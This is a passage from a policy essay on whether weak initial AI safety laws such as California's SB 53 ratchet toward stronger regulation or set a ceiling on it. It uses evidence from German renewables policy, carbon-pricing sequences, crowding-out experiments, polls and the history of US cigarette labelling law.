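Germany's support for renewable electricity shows how a sequence of laws might remove several of these barriers. In 2000 the government guaranteed renewable producers a fixed price and a connection to the grid. Solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, and the law aimed partly to lower the cost of solar by giving manufacturers a protected market in which to learn. Solar costs later fell close to those of fossil fuels, although by the 2010s global markets were driving most of the decline.

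The guaranteed price also attracted investors and manufacturers from outside the traditional power industry, who formed a lobby strong enough to resist the large utilities. The environment ministry gained experience of energy policy, and in 2002 the government transferred responsibility for renewables to it from the economics ministry, which was more sympathetic to established industry. Germany first aimed for 20% renewable electricity by 2020, raised this target to 30% in the late 2000s, and later added a target of at least 80% by 2050.

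The early policy also created new problems. The surcharge that paid for it rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, and after public criticism the government moved towards setting support by auction. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, had at least partial exemptions from the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues also report anecdotal evidence that the renewables lobby opposed a stricter carbon price because the price would have replaced subsidies that the lobby's members relied on. A coalition that wins one stronger policy may therefore resist the next.

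Pahle and colleagues say that to show a sequence worked, a researcher must identify a barrier, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard, and offer the German and Californian cases as a source of hypotheses.

### What the order of climate policies can prove

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, looked for sequences of policies leading to carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found that they were "a consistent pattern in the data". Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), sets out the method.

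They combined a database of national climate policies with World Bank records of carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes. They then sorted the policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies, research and carbon pricing, and six sectors, one of them for policies with no specific target. To find the usual order, they compared the types two at a time. For any types X and Y, they calculated how often Y came first:

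*f*(Y before X) = cases in which a country had adopted Y by the year before it first adopted X ÷ all cases in which it adopted X

Y counted as the earlier type if the figure for Y before X was higher than the figure for X before Y. Comparing all 28 pairs of the eight types produces a single ranking.

By the end of 2020, 15 countries with adequate data had a national carbon price. Carbon pricing was the last type of climate policy adopted in 12 of them, compared with about two if the order were random. These countries also already had more climate policies than countries without a carbon price. When they adopted the price, they had used an average of 29.5 of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector. That was about 11 more than randomly chosen countries that had no carbon price at that point, averaged over 1,000 rounds of random matching.

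The order is regular, but that does not show that the earlier policies made carbon pricing possible. Governments may do the easy things first. If subsidies are popular and carbon prices are not, the carbon price will come last even if the subsidies did nothing to help it. The rankings also cover only countries that reached a carbon price, so they cannot show how often early measures took the place of one. Several of the largest emitters had built up a similar range of policies by 2020 without a national carbon price. They may have been close to adopting one, or they may have been unable to go further.

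Linsenmeier and colleagues do not assume the link is causal. It weakened when they accounted for national characteristics such as income and fossil fuel reserves, so part of it probably reflects differences between countries that affect both early policies and carbon pricing. A government that already intends to price carbon may also introduce subsidies first to make the price easier to bear. The 15 countries are also not independent cases, since Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom all acquired their carbon price through the same EU scheme.

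*The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found robust evidence that carbon pricing spreads between countries. This could help explain why countries that adopted it more recently seem to have needed fewer policies beforehand.

A similar pattern in AI law would be just as ambiguous. If states pass disclosure rules, then audits, then limits on releasing dangerous models, the first step may have led to the others, or legislators may have started with what was easiest to pass. Even if the first step did lead to the others, the process might be too slow. On average, earlier climate policies preceded the carbon price by about five years in the EU countries and 18 years in Canada.

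### Who would fight for the next AI law?

The four barriers offer a way to judge whether SB 53 is a useful first step, apart from any good it does directly.

| Barrier | Form it takes for frontier AI | What SB 53 does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The auditing industry is young and has little experience of frontier developers | Little, because it does not require audits |
| Distribution | A few rich companies bear the cost, and the benefit is spread across the public | Little, because it creates no large group of beneficiaries |
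| Institutions | State officials have little experience of frontier AI | Some help, because they receive incident reports and risk summaries |
| Free riding | Governors worry that strict rules will drive AI companies elsewhere | Some help, if other states adopt similar rules |

The climate strategy fits AI least well on free riding. Pahle and colleagues suggest that differing state rules can hamper commerce and so prompt a national government to act. This has worked for cars, where California's emissions standards have repeatedly led to stricter federal ones. But the federal Clean Air Act allows California to seek permission for stricter standards and lets other states adopt them. Without a similar provision for AI, complaints about differing state laws could just as easily lead Congress to limit how strict those laws can be.

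The way benefits are distributed may be the hardest barrier. Most research on policy feedback concerns programmes that pay benefits to large groups, such as veterans or pensioners. A transparency law has no comparable group of beneficiaries. Everyone gains if it makes a catastrophe less likely, but few people will notice, and nobody receives a payment they would organise to defend. *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* suggests that the most important supporters of a lasting policy may not be voters.

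Auditing firms are the most promising source of support for further regulation. Pierson describes how AARP, now a powerful lobby for older people, attracted members by selling insurance that filled gaps in American health coverage. In Sweden, unions grew stronger after the government let them run unemployment funds. Mandatory audits could similarly guarantee auditing firms customers, giving them a financial reason to defend the requirement and seek to extend it. By this reasoning, the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, is more likely than SB 53 to generate support for further regulation, though it is too new to tell. However, auditors might prefer more audits to tougher ones, especially if developers choose and pay them.

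SB 53 gives safety staff at AI companies some influence. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, these staff have a stronger argument when they ask for more time or money. They are also well placed to see which disclosures lack substance. But they are few and depend on their employers, so they are unlikely to campaign openly for stricter rules. Some could help strengthen regulation later by taking jobs in state agencies or auditing firms.

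Whistleblowers are more likely than routine reports to cause a sudden change. One well-documented account of a developer hiding a serious danger might build more support for the next bill than years of such reports. But these disclosures are rare and unpredictable, and SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is narrow.

The remaining candidates are companies that already comply, and they have the most money and lobbyists. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety framework gives up little when the law requires one, and it benefits when its rivals have to do the same. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with this motive but does not prove it. Companies with this motive have more reason to support what Pahle and colleagues call "ratcheting out", or applying rules more widely, than "ratcheting up", or making them stricter.

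A company may also support regulation only up to the standard it already meets, as OpenAI's warning against "policy creep" suggests. Like the German renewables lobby, companies that support one step may oppose the next. They might accept stricter laws as their safety practices improve, but until then some of the first laws' most powerful supporters could also push hardest to limit how strict later laws can be.

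## Whether a weak law satisfies public demand

Companies that support one safety law and oppose the next will find it easier to oppose the second if the first has satisfied everyone else. The ceiling argument assumes that a weak law has this effect by using up a limited supply of political will. Three ideas from political science could each explain a loss of political will, but in one of them the law is not the cause.

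### Three reasons demand might fall

In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that much regulation reassures the public without having much effect on the companies concerned. Most people have no organisation to track what happens after a law passes, so they take comfort from its existence and lose interest. The companies keep paying attention and retain their influence over how officials apply it. If SB 53 is symbolic legislation, people should have become less worried about AI after Newsom signed it, while developers carried on much as before. A drop in worry alone would not prove Edelman right, because people could also be less worried if the law had made AI safer.

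Anthony Downs, an economist, thought that interest in a problem fades whether or not a law passes. In a 1972 article on the environmental movement, he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public has not noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm people, who are confident that a determined effort can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
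4. Many become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from brief revivals, but programmes and offices that date from the peak live on.

By this account, interest in AI safety would eventually fade even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53, so a drop in concern after he signed it would be poor evidence that the law caused the drop. Downs also gives advocates a reason to take what they can get while people are paying attention, since their gains tend to outlast the attention. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that directly hurt only a minority, that stem from something that benefits many people or a powerful few, and that do not stay exciting for long. AI fits the last condition badly, because journalists keep having new models and accidents to report.

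Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on American attitudes to government spending. In his model, people compare the policy they want with the policy they have:

demand for more policy = policy people want − policy already in place

When the government does more, public demand for further action falls. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending.

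A weak law should therefore reduce demand only a little. Suppose people want 60 units of regulation and have 10. A weak law that adds another 10 leaves them 40 short instead of 50. If an alarming incident then raises what they want to 75, they are 55 short, more than before the law passed. People would stop asking for more only if a weak law was all they wanted, or if they mistook it for a strong one, as Edelman feared.

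Testing these ideas requires different poll questions. Asking people how worried they are can show whether a law has reassured them, and asking them to name the most important issues measures their attention. The thermostat model is about the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have, so the best test of it is to ask whether the government has done too little.

### Experiments on small and large measures

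Researchers have tested a related effect, called crowding out, in which a small measure lowers support for a larger one. A 2019 study by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein is a close parallel to the weak-law problem. The larger measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the small one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives. Under the nudge, electricity companies would enrol customers in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

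For the first of six experiments, they recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read about both policies and then imagined being a policymaker. Half, chosen at random, could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

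In later experiments the researchers varied the cost of the tax, the subject of the nudge and the order of the decisions.

| Comparison | Support for the larger policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with more emphasis on its cost | 46% | 38% |
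| Carbon tax and green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax and an unrelated pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, decided before or after the nudge | 61% | 43% |
| Larger Social Security scheme, decided before or after a pension nudge | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, policy school alumni | 76% | 59% |
| Larger Social Security scheme, policy school alumni | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, last experiment | 70% | 60% |

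Four of the smaller drops could be due to chance by the usual 5% standard, but the pattern is consistent. The pension nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first also did not reduce support for the nudge.

In the last experiment, the effect disappeared when participants read that the nudge would do little because most carbon emissions come from other sources. Support for the tax in this group was 72%, compared with 60% among people who decided on the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge barely changed, at 79% compared with 82%. Telling people that the government could use revenue from the tax to lower other taxes worked about as well.

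Supporters of a weak AI law might therefore avoid crowding out support for stronger regulation by explaining how little the law does, perhaps without making it less popular. The Carnegie Endowment came close to this by calling SB 53 a first step, while the governor's office may have reassured people more by presenting it as a national model. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021), a review of research on household behaviour, similarly recommended presenting small actions as steps towards a higher goal.

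Other researchers have found crowding out when people think about their own efforts. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. People randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also seemed to consider individual action more important relative to regulation, and energy and the environment a less important issue. The drop in support for the tax was larger among those who had done more to save energy.

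*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown, 2022) found something similar in New Zealand. The study surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to a summary by the research institute Landcare Research, this lowered support for climate policy in agriculture and was less likely to affect support for biodiversity policy. Both studies are less comparable to SB 53 than the nudge experiments are, because they compare private behaviour with government action instead of one policy with another.

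Swiss evidence suggests instead that earlier policies can increase support for stricter ones. Montfort and colleagues (2023) surveyed voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a stricter climate law. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had brought benefits were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, especially if they were conservative or did not consider climate change a pressing issue. Areas with more electric-car charging stations also showed more support for carbon prices in transport. But the researchers could not randomly assign people's opinions of past policy, and people who like climate policy in general may both rate it as effective and want more of it.

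The Swiss and American results may both be right. A charging station makes a carbon price easier to live with, while the American participants had not experienced the nudge and may have seen it as a way to avoid a tax. SB 53 gives voters no comparable benefit, but they would not pay directly for AI audits, so they have less reason to look for a cheaper substitute. It is uncertain how much the cost to voters matters. Hagmann and colleagues believe that nudges offer false hope of solving a problem without much cost, yet the nudge did not reduce support for the tax any more when they described the tax as more expensive.

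The participants also decided within minutes of reading about the small measure, so their choices may not predict those of someone who glanced at a headline about SB 53 a year ago.

It is also unclear whether legislators would react as survey respondents do. The best evidence comes from the 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school who took part in one of the experiments. Just over half said their past or present work involved public policy, and crowding out also appeared among them, so training and experience evidently did not prevent it. But the choices were hypothetical, and a real legislator must also deal with party leaders, lobbyists and a public record. The sponsor of a weak law may want credit for a second law, or may hesitate to admit that the first was inadequate.

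### Opinion since the first laws

If SB 53 satisfied the public, demand for regulation should have fallen after Newsom signed it in September 2025. At least two polling organisations each asked the same questions before and after the signing. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks directly about regulation.

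| Opinion of US adults | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% (April 2025) | 76% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
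| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

None of these figures fell. Even dissatisfaction with transparency, the main thing SB 53 requires, rose slightly, although that question covers all businesses that use AI, not just frontier developers. Pew's two-point change is too small to mean much, but the longer trend in its surveys is clear. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

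Other pollsters first asked about regulation after SB 53 became law, so their results cannot show an initial drop in demand but could show a later one. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of Americans in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% thought so in June and July. The centre interviewed the same 1,241 people both times, which makes real changes easier to detect, but this rise could still be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion.

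*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a clearer increase. In October 2026, 66% of respondents wanted more AI regulation, up six points since December 2025. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more, and only 12% of all respondents wanted less.

Polls with no earlier results for comparison also show high concern a year after SB 53. In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac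 University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

This is strong evidence that the first laws did not fully satisfy public demand for regulation, but they may still have reduced it. If support for more regulation would have risen ten points without SB 53 and rose only five with it, a national poll would show only the five-point increase.

Perhaps few voters know that the state laws exist, though the Annenberg survey did not measure this. Just over half of its respondents said the federal government should lead on regulating AI, 15% chose the states, and the rest were unsure. People who expect Congress to act may not see a Californian law as the answer, even if they hear about it. A weak federal law would probably get more attention than the state laws have, and so might reassure people more.

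The state laws have not obviously increased trust in government either. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI. Democratic governors signed all the state laws on frontier AI, but Democrats' views of federal regulation probably depend more on the Trump administration than on anything California or New York has done.

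News about AI also keeps renewing public attention. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. In Downs's terms, such news can return people to the stage of alarm before they get bored. Any calming effect of the laws would be easier to see in a year with little AI news.

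An experiment could test sooner whether a weak law reassures people. Researchers could describe SB 53 to a random half of a sample and ask everyone whether they support mandatory audits. With about 350 people in each half, the experiment would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%. A third group could read the same description plus what SB 53 omits, to test whether this removes any crowding out, as it did for the green energy nudge.

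### Legislators, donors and campaign staff

Public demand can persist while the people who turn it into laws run out of time, money or interest. Opinion polls provide little evidence about this, partly because voters can want a law without caring much about it. Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share that included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A legislator may therefore lose very little support by blocking an audit bill that two-thirds of voters want.

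Party competition does not yet add much pressure. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Either party might try to win over the adults who trust neither, but neither party has a strong reputation on AI to protect.

Legislators have limited time for hearings and negotiations. After passing one AI law, they can justify putting off the next by saying that the first needs time to work, even if they do not believe it has solved the problem. In California they can also wait for the state's first official recommendations on updating SB 53. But the later laws in Illinois and California show that legislators there were still interested.

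Donors may lose interest sooner than voters do. Some will want to move on to a new cause after a visible victory, and others may decide that elections matter more than bills now that AI companies and investors are spending heavily on election campaigns. But a victory can also attract donors who had thought AI regulation was hopeless.

Campaign staff may be the scarcest resource. The Secure AI Project's work in Illinois after SB 53 suggests that its staff were still motivated. But advocates who win a first law also have to monitor compliance, advise officials on updates and resist federal attempts to override it, which leaves them less time to campaign for a second. Holding out for a strong bill also takes staff time, and the campaign for SB 1047 ended in a veto.

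Researchers could look for this kind of exhaustion by comparing the number of hearings on AI, and the budgets and staff numbers of advocacy groups, before and after a first law. If these fell while public demand stayed high, a political limit on stronger regulation could be forming that opinion polls would not show.

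## Cigarette labelling from 1965 to the present

Both sides of the argument over weak first laws cite the history of cigarette regulation. Those who think weak laws lead to stronger ones note that Congress began by requiring a mild warning label in 1965 and by 2009 had given a federal agency power to regulate cigarettes themselves. Those who fear that weak laws block stronger ones reply that this took 44 years, and that for most of that time federal law stopped the states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

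### The stronger rule that Congress replaced

In January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, who led the US Public Health Service, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe 1979), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, reports that health groups, federal agencies and the tobacco industry could each veto any proposed member without giving a reason, so the industry could hardly call the committee biased.

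A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced that it planned to require health warnings. The rule it issued in June would require every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and several other states also moved to regulate labels or advertising. The House commerce committee then asked the FTC to wait while Congress studied the subject, and the FTC agreed.

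In July 1965 Congress passed a law of its own, the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965). It had four main parts:

- Every pack had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health."
- No state or federal body could require any other health statement on the pack.
- No state or federal body could require a health statement in cigarette advertising, but this bar would expire on July 1, 1969.
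- The FTC and the health department had to report to Congress every year and recommend any new laws they thought necessary.

The expiry date was a compromise between the House, which had voted to bar advertising rules permanently, and the Senate, which had voted to bar them for three years. A group of senators and representatives urged President Johnson to veto the bill, writing that it protected "only the cigarette industry".

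The FTC had already issued a stronger rule. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court described the 1965 act as adopting half of that rule, the half about packs, and Congress chose much softer wording for it. The Court also called the FTC's rule and the requirements that states were considering "the catalyst" for the act. The first attempts at strong regulation therefore provoked a weaker federal law that overrode them.

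The FTC's rule might not have survived without the act. The industry disputed the agency's power to issue such rules, and Congress deliberately left the question open. A federal appeals court upheld that power in 1973, in a case about octane labels on petrol pumps, but a court might have ruled differently in 1965. Congress could also have cancelled the rule without replacing it.

Later federal law was slow to match the rule. Print advertisements began carrying warnings in 1972. Congress did not require a pack warning that mentioned cancer until 1984, and none of the warnings it chose that year mentioned death.

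### How the expiry date shaped the 1969 act

The annual reports soon gave Congress reasons to do more. In 1967 the FTC found "virtually no evidence" that the pack warning had any significant effect, and in 1968 it recommended banning or restricting cigarette advertising on radio and television. Members of Congress introduced bills for stronger warnings, limits on advertising and taxes based on tar and nicotine, but none passed in 1967 or 1968.

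Until the expiry date of July 1, 1969, the industry could keep the existing rules by blocking every new bill. After that date, regulators would be free to act unless Congress passed a new law, so the industry now needed one. Regulators were already preparing. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed to ban cigarette commercials. In May the FTC revived its plan for a strong warning in all cigarette advertisements. In June the California Senate voted to ban print and broadcast cigarette advertising.

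In June the House passed a bill that strengthened the label but stopped federal agencies from regulating advertising for another six years. The earlier bar on such regulation expired before the Senate acted. On July 22 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would stop advertising on radio and television by September 1970. In December the Senate voted 70 to 7 for a bill that banned broadcast cigarette advertising. The two houses agreed on a final text in March 1970, and the president signed the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970) on April 1.

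The new label read "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health". The act banned cigarette advertising on radio and television after January 1, 1971. It blocked the FTC's rule on other advertising only until July 1971, and the agency extended the warning to print advertisements in 1972.

The states fared much worse under the 1969 act. The 1965 act had stopped them from requiring a health "statement" in advertising. The 1969 act barred any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law might impose on cigarette advertising or promotion. The restriction also applied to cities and counties and had no expiry date. Congress backdated it to July 1, 1969, so that no state could regulate in the gap between the two laws.

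The expiry date is the best evidence in this history that an early law can lead to stronger regulation. Similar bills had failed in the previous Congress, and both federal agencies timed their proposals to the date. The chairman of the House committee opened his 1969 hearings by recalling that Congress had promised to re-examine the subject before the law expired. But the same deadline gave the industry a chance to ask for wider preemption, and Congress tightened federal regulation and took power from the states as part of the same bargain.

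The broadcast ban was also only a partial defeat for the industry. In 1967 the FCC had upheld a complaint by John Banzhaf, a lawyer, and ordered stations that ran cigarette commercials to give significant time to the case against smoking. Once the commercials stopped, stations could still broadcast antismoking messages but no longer had to. According to federal figures, cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970, while these messages were on air, and rose again over the next three years. The stricter law may therefore have curtailed messages that were reducing smoking, although the timing alone does not prove that they caused the fall.

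### What the preemption clause blocked

Congress strengthened the label again in 1984 with the Comprehensive Smoking Education Act, which replaced the single warning with four more explicit ones that companies had to rotate. One said that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. The act did not change the states' powers over advertising.

By then smokers were testing the preemption clause in court. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, developed lung cancer and sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983. She died the next year, and her husband and then her son continued the case. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one company, Liggett, had broken promises it made in its advertising. The jury awarded her estate nothing because it held her 80% responsible for her own illness.

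The companies argued that the federal labelling laws protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. In 1992 seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the 1965 act had not affected damages suits. On the 1969 act, three justices would have allowed every claim and two would have blocked every claim. The other four would have allowed some claims and blocked others, and their position decided the outcome.

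| Claim about the companies' conduct after the 1969 act | Result in *Cipollone* |
|---|---|
| Their advertising should have included more warnings or clearer ones | Barred |
| Their advertising played down the dangers and so cancelled out the warning label | Barred |
| They broke specific promises in their advertising | Allowed |
| They lied about important facts, or hid them when state law required disclosure by some route other than advertising | Allowed |
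| They conspired to mislead the public about the dangers | Allowed |

The Senate's version of the 1969 act would have overridden any state "statute or regulation" on cigarette advertising, but the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills changed this phrase to "State law". That change allowed the four justices, twenty-two years later, to read the clause as covering the judge-made rules under which people sue for damages. The companies seem not to have noticed for years that they could use the clause as a defence. The Supreme Court observed that the case was apparently the first in which they had done so.

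*Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) concerned state rules rather than a private lawsuit. The attorney general of Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and had limited how low nearby shops could place indoor advertisements. Massachusetts argued that it was regulating the location of advertisements, not their statements about health. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the 1969 act overrode these rules for cigarettes.

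The labelling act preempted Massachusetts's cigarette advertising rules but did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco. The Court struck down the matching rules for those products anyway, because they restricted too much speech. Massachusetts might therefore have lost the case even if it had had full power to regulate cigarette advertising. The state kept its rules requiring shops to put tobacco products behind the counter.

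In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tobacco companies. Smokers in Maine had accused Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, of deceiving them by describing cigarettes as "light" and as having "lowered tar and nicotine". The trial court threw out the claim, relying on *Cipollone* and *Lorillard*, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that Maine's law against deceptive business practices applied to every industry, so the duty it imposed was not "based on smoking and health".

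The labelling laws also delayed stronger regulation in a way their preemption clause did not cover. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and issued rules meant to protect young people. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), again by five votes to four. One of its main reasons was that Congress had passed a series of weaker tobacco laws since 1965, including the labelling acts, and had chosen warnings and advertising limits over FDA control. The majority took this as evidence that Congress had not authorised the stronger regulation.

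The FDA had also hurt its own case by telling Congress for decades that it had no such power. According to a summary of tobacco laws by CDC, the federal public health agency, the FDA had also declined in 1963 to treat tobacco as hazardous under a 1960 law on dangerous household substances. The labelling acts were an important reason the agency lost, but not the only one, and the defeat delayed federal regulation of the product by another nine years.

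### The 2009 act and the missing graphic warnings

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA the authority that the Court had denied it. The agency can set standards for what cigarettes contain, inspect factories and review new tobacco products before companies sell them. It cannot ban cigarettes outright or require manufacturers to remove all the nicotine.

The act also gave states back the power to restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising for health reasons, though not its content. Rules like those in Massachusetts no longer conflict with the federal labelling law, but they must still satisfy the Constitution's protection of speech. States can still set stricter rules than federal law on where and to whom shops sell tobacco, but they may not set their own standards for the product.

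Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the act. Its competitors complained that new limits on marketing would protect the company's lead. This support makes it harder to credit the act entirely to pressure that had built up since 1965, though a company's support does not make a law weak.

Congress also ordered much stronger warnings. It listed nine statements, including "Smoking can kill you", and told the FDA to pair them with colour pictures of the harm that smoking does. The warnings were to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack and at least a fifth of each advertisement. More than 17 years later, none of these illustrated warnings has taken effect, as the Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) notes. That ruling, from a federal appeals court, sets out what happened:

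1. In 2011 the FDA issued its first set of pictures. Another appeals court struck them down in 2012, holding that the agency had not shown they would reduce smoking and that forcing companies to print them violated free speech.
2. The FDA took until 2019 to propose a replacement and issued it in 2020. This rule required 11 warnings and kept only two of the nine that Congress had written.
3. A Texas court blocked the new rule on free speech grounds in 2022. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in 2024 and sent the remaining objections back to the Texas court, which then postponed the rule because the FDA had probably exceeded its powers.
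4. In 2025 a Georgia court cancelled the rule nationwide because the FDA had not shown the public important data while it was drafting it.
5. On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas postponement. It held that Congress had probably allowed the FDA to require the nine listed warnings and no others.

The FDA has appealed the Georgia decision. Caulder's *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss* (2026) reported that the companies were still filing arguments in April. If the FDA loses, it may need years to finish another rule, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit* (2025). Packs still carry the text warnings from 1984.

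In July 2026 health groups sued the FDA over a policy of not enforcing the law against some new products that it has not fully reviewed. *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) alleges that companies can qualify once the agency has checked that their application is complete, before any scientific review. It compares this with a 2017 policy that let most e-cigarettes stay on sale without authorisation until a court struck it down. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but they show how a strong law can remain in place while an agency stops applying part of it.

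### Ratchet, ceiling or neither

The events do not all point the same way, and the 1969 and 2009 acts each fit both patterns.

| Event | Pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 act | Ceiling | It replaced a stronger FTC rule and stopped the states from adding warnings |
| 1969 act | Ratchet for federal rules, ceiling for states | It banned broadcast advertising and permanently widened preemption |
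| 1984 act | Ratchet | It made the warnings more explicit |
| *Cipollone* (1992) | Partly a ceiling | It blocked suits over missing warnings but allowed suits over fraud |
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Ceiling | The Court cited the weaker laws as a reason to deny the FDA authority |
| *Lorillard* (2001) | Ceiling | The 1969 act overrode a state's limits on cigarette advertising |
| *Altria* (2008) | Neither | It kept an existing type of lawsuit available |
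| 2009 act | Mostly a ratchet | It regulated the product and returned some power to the states, but capped their product standards |
| Graphic warning cases (2011 to 2026) | Neither | Courts blocked the rules because of free speech and the FDA's own errors |

Congress steadily strengthened the label by amending the 1965 act. This fits the ratchet argument, but it took 19 years to get from "may be hazardous" to a warning about lung cancer. The federal limits on further regulation applied almost entirely to the states, which lost their power over cigarette advertising in 1969 and regained part of it 40 years later.

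### Did the labelling laws matter much?

Adult smoking fell throughout this period. According to the federal government's National Health Interview Survey, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 37% in 1970, 30% in 1985, 27% in 1992, 23% in 2001 and 21% in 2009. By 2022 fewer than 12% did. Between 1965 and 2009 the rate fell by an average of about half a percentage point a year, and it didn't drop sharply after any of the labelling acts.

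A rival explanation is that most of the progress came from measures the preemption clause did not cover. The clause concerned labels, advertising and promotion, so governments remained free to tax cigarettes, ban smoking indoors and raise the minimum age for buying them.

Taxes are the best documented of these measures. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. The federal tax stayed at eight cents a pack from 1951 until the end of 1982 and had reached $1.01 by April 2009. Many states also raised their own taxes. Bans on indoor smoking began in a few places in the 1970s and spread widely. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found that cities often acted before their states. These bans protected other people from smoke and made smoking less convenient and less acceptable.

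Lawsuits and leaked documents changed the politics of tobacco. In 1994, researchers and journalists obtained internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson showing that its executives had privately accepted for decades that nicotine was addictive. State attorneys general sued the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising on billboards. The companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once. Because they had agreed to the limits, the settlement could restrict advertising in ways that the 1969 act stopped states from imposing by law.

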